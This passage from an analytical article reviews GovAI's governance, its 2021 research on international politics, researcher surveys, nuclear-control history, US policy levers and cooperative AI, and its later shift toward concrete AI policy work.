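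In November 2026, the board consisted of Toner, McCauley, Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to GovAI. Ord, who was on the board after the 2024 change, was no longer listed. None of the four worked at an AI company, going by the descriptions on the page. But they had past ties to the Centre: Ding wrote or co-wrote four of the papers in the 2021 report, and Ó hÉigeartaigh once worked as an administrator at FHI.

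GovAI has not updated its conflict-of-interest policy to reflect these improvements. In May 2026, the page still listed Dafoe as the chair of GovAI's advisers and Effective Ventures as its sponsor, a year and a half after GovAI and Effective Ventures had separated. The outdated page made the Centre look less independent of DeepMind than it was. GovAI does update other legal pages, as its *Privacy Policy* (2026) dates from July and names both the American and the British organisation.

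## What the Centre's research shows about AI governance in 2021

International politics is the largest subject on GovAI's publication list, with eight of the 24 entries if the history paper on nuclear weapons is included. Ding's four papers are about technology and national power. Three others, on reputation, coercion and the balance between attack and defence, don't mention AI in their titles and would fit equally well on a list of research about war.

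The other subjects have fewer papers. Korinek co-wrote all four economics papers, and both survey papers report on the same survey of AI researchers. Of the six papers on law and policy, two study the ethics statements that the NeurIPS conference began to require in 2020, and only one reviews the powers of a government.

OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, but the closest work to large language models on the main list is a test of how well AI can classify text after seeing a few examples. Only one title, on the affiliates' list, mentions large language models. No title or summary proposes rules specifically for the most capable AI systems, which later became the Centre's main subject.

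### What AI researchers thought

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked AI researchers whom they trusted and what work they objected to. Most earlier surveys of AI researchers had asked when machines would reach various milestones. In September and October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. They compared the answers with a 2018 poll of 2,000 American adults.

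The two groups agreed about a good deal. Both put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among their top five problems. The largest differences were about international politics:

| Average rating, from 0 to 3 | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of managing US–China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
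| Trust in the US military (researchers working in the US) | 0.73 | 1.56 |

Researchers rated competition with China well below the other 12 problems on the list, while a third of the Centre's publications were about relations between states. The wording may have lowered the score, because respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to "carefully manage" each problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some respondents thought the risk was real but didn't expect careful management to help.

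The researchers' opposition to military work depended on its purpose. While 58% strongly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own employer took up such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. This is easy to say in a survey, but AI workers had protested before. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project, and Google did not renew the contract.

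Of the respondents, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016. The definition of AI safety changed between the surveys, so it isn't clear how much opinion had moved. 59% agreed that institutions should review the ethics of research before publishing it. 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

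The people who replied were more likely to be academics than those who didn't, and had weaker citation records. Their answers predated GPT-3 and were 19 months old when the paper came out.

Later surveys have asked more specific questions. In 2023 GovAI surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about particular safety practices, and found overwhelming support for many of them. Because the group was small and selected, its answers can't update the 2019 percentages. The evidence on public opinion has improved more clearly. GovAI surveyed over 13,000 people in 11 countries, and in 2025 Dreksler and others introduced a database of more than 200 surveys, so comparisons no longer have to depend on one American poll.

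### The plan to give up the bomb

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) looked for lessons in the years 1944 to 1951, when influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on nuclear weapons.

In March 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the US State Department. They assumed inspections alone would not be enough, so under their plan a new UN body would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work itself. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. The new body would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

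Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal at the UN that June, made it tougher. The Baruch Plan removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It left mining and refining to private companies and began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable.

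The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan. Countries would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months and punish violations under their own laws. The veto would stay. When Baruch's plan came to a vote in December, ten countries supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan had several problems, any of which might have made it fail. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only its secret progress and its unknown uranium reserves to bargain with, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to commit themselves. A fairer order might have fixed that, but no schedule could fix the problem that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans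 would have looked like a mortal threat to Stalin.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years, and Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. The authors think better policymaking would probably not have led to an agreement, which would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or much less conflict over Europe and Asia.

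They conclude that a frightening technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy, but that much of the support will be shallow or cynical. They don't conclude that international control is hopeless. They also list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, most of which make AI harder to control. For example, private companies develop most of it, other countries find it harder to verify, and its military value has no obvious limit.

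The talks failed, and perhaps neither side meant them seriously, so there may be little to learn from them. The authors accept that they have only one case and few good sources on the Soviet side. They recommend studying how people made decisions along the way instead of relying on the outcome. That is sensible, but there are so many decisions that a reader can find support for almost any lesson.

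Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies the same history to superintelligent AI. The essay tentatively favours partial, targeted enforcement over a single powerful monopoly, citing the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957 as an example. But the failure of the larger plan doesn't show that smaller ones work, and Zaidi and Dafoe's account ends in 1951, before the agency existed.

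### Powers the US government already had

In *AI Policy Levers*, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and seven colleagues ask how the US government could use its existing legal powers to influence AI. According to GovAI's summary, they describe the legal basis and past uses of each power, then judge how plausible it would be to apply it to AI.

Export controls are a good example of such a power. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sells sensitive technology abroad. Two other relevant laws are older than the term "artificial intelligence". The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, and the government can also use it to demand information from industry. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publication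 would harm national security.

Because these powers were already in law, the government could soon use two of them on AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips for training AI systems. A year later President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training of their most powerful models. That requirement rested on a president's order, so President Trump could end it quickly, and he revoked the order in January 2025.

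### Cooperative AI

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a new research field to study situations in which people or machines could all be better off but can't easily achieve this, and to use AI to help them.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Suppose one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. The second player then has to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal, and so cooperates. It is difficult, however, to make a promise that the other player can believe.

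The authors divide the skills that cooperation needs into four groups, and illustrate them with self-driving cars:

- Understanding: a car has to work out whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication: it has to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.
- Commitment: another driver may let it change lanes only if it can promise to keep moving and not stay in front.
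- Institutions: drivers as a group may need something like a well-designed congestion charge.

The same skills matter in a pandemic, when countries need to report outbreaks honestly and keep their promises to share supplies. That is a much harder problem, and the authors don't expect AI to solve it soon.

They also devote a section to possible harms. Criminals can cooperate too, and companies that let AI set their prices might collude without discussing it. Some skills that help an agent cooperate also help it deceive or coerce. This weakens the case for the field, because making AI systems better at cooperating is only useful if it doesn't harm people outside the deal.

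Garfinkel traced the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation to this paper. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, names Dafoe, one of the paper's authors, as a founder of the foundation. His role makes Garfinkel's claim easy to believe, but the foundation is weaker evidence of the paper's influence than if strangers had read the paper and acted on it.

The cooperation problems in the 2020 paper have become more practical because AI agents now make phone calls and buy things online. In 2025, GovAI researchers and others proposed "agent infrastructure", or shared technical systems outside the agents. One example is a protocol that ties an agent to its user, so that someone is accountable if the agent breaks the law. This is a specific version of what the 2020 paper called commitments and institutions. A larger group, including some of the Centre's researchers, published a study of the risks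 from many AI systems interacting.

### What outsiders made of it

The research drew little public comment on the EA Forum, where both comments under the annual report were about a donor. But in December 2021, a reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for potential donors commented on nine of the Centre's papers. The reviewer thought the Centre's work at Oxford had been quite good and would presumably stay that way, although the Centre might miss the university's prestige.

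The reviewer was less sure how useful individual papers were. *AI Policy Levers* seemed mostly about competition with China rather than controlling very powerful AI, a problem that would exist even under a world government. Much of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* seemed to concern coordination between humans. The reviewer found many of the survey's results unsurprising, apart from the disappointing finding that researchers worried less than the public about whether AI would share human values.

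These objections come from a reviewer who was mainly interested in catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and who warned readers to assume possible conflicts of interest with every organisation in the review. A specialist in international relations might have wanted more papers on competition with China. But the reviewer was right that it was often unclear who was supposed to use the research, or for what.

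### Training people or giving advice

In the September 2020 essay *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) contrasted two ways of valuing research. On the "product model", research is worth funding because it answers a question, as vaccine research does. On the "field building model", most of its value comes from researchers gaining expertise, authority and connections, and from training junior people. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the written results.

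Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He predicted that any plan written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much would depend on the details of the moment. In 1946 the outcome had depended on espionage, American public opinion and the personalities of men like Baruch. In such a crisis, it helps to have experts who have thought about the problem for years and whom the decision-makers trust. Dafoe still wanted researchers to aim for good papers, since that is how they develop expertise and earn trust.

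This is a plausible account of how advice reaches governments, but it is hard to test. The 80% is Dafoe's own estimate, and he didn't show how he reached it. One could also use the model to justify almost any project, because a paper's author learns something even if nobody uses the paper.

Anderljung argued for concrete advice when he announced a new policy team on 1 August 2022. GovAI wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do "in the next few years". In the interview *Markus Anderljung on the AI policy landscape*, Anderljung also suggested that people who want to influence AI companies should look for problems the companies have or will soon have. An official drafting a bill needs an answer to a specific question and may not have time to wait for people in the field to become better educated.

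The disagreement is largely about timing. If the important decisions are ten years away, detailed proposals will be out of date by then, so it makes sense to train people. Once governments are writing rules, general insight is much less useful unless someone turns it into a recommendation. The two approaches also depend on each other, since advisers must first develop expertise.

The Centre's research had begun to change before it left Oxford. In the thread under the June 2021 announcement, Anderljung wrote that most of its work had been "fairly foundational", but that the past year or two had brought more research with fairly concrete advice for policymakers, including papers on technical standards and on competition law. He said this was because the field was maturing, governments increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some of his colleagues wanted to do more practical work. The 2021 list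 fits his description, as it includes *AI Policy Levers* and a chapter on Britain's defences against extreme risks as well as papers on the theory of war.

### The turn to policy

The policy team started with Anderljung, Schuett and Lennart Heim, who covered three subjects. One was compute, the processing power needed to train AI, which governments might use to monitor or restrict powerful systems. None of the 24 titles from 2021 mentions it. The other two were how AI companies should manage themselves and what regulation now would help with later risks from more advanced AI.

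By 2025 the change was almost complete. GovAI's annual report for that year lists 28 publications. Going by their titles, 15 are about the risks, regulation or development of advanced AI, seven are about AI agents, four are about economics and two are about the opinions of the public or local officials. None is about the theory of war or the history of an earlier technology. The closest to international politics are a paper on sharing AI's benefits between countries and a comparison of data centre costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

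The questions have also become narrower and more numerical. Luca Righetti, for example, estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. In his scenario, AI lets another 10% of people with a science degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1%. The experts who reviewed the estimate reached similar figures but were very uncertain.

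In economics, the Centre's researchers and their co-authors have shifted from studying how AI might affect wages to measuring its effects in the workplace. In one randomised trial, AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. GovAI staff now advise companies and governments directly, and Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

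In some respects, the Centre studied the wrong things in 2021. Large language models were already available, and chips were a fairly obvious thing for governments to control. But many of the later papers would have had no subject in 2021. Companies had not yet published the safety frameworks that GovAI now analyses, and the EU had only just proposed its AI Act. The authors also changed. Dafoe and Ding, who wrote much of the earlier work on international politics, are not on the 2025 list.

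Some careers fit Dafoe's idea that the people matter more than the papers. Jade Leung co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* and the chapter on extreme risks in Britain. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Anderljung worked on both publications and on the survey before he started advising governments. But these two examples were picked afterwards because they succeeded, and both people might have reached the same positions without this work. Testing Dafoe's idea would require following all the 2021 authors and comparing them with similar researchers who went straight into policy work.
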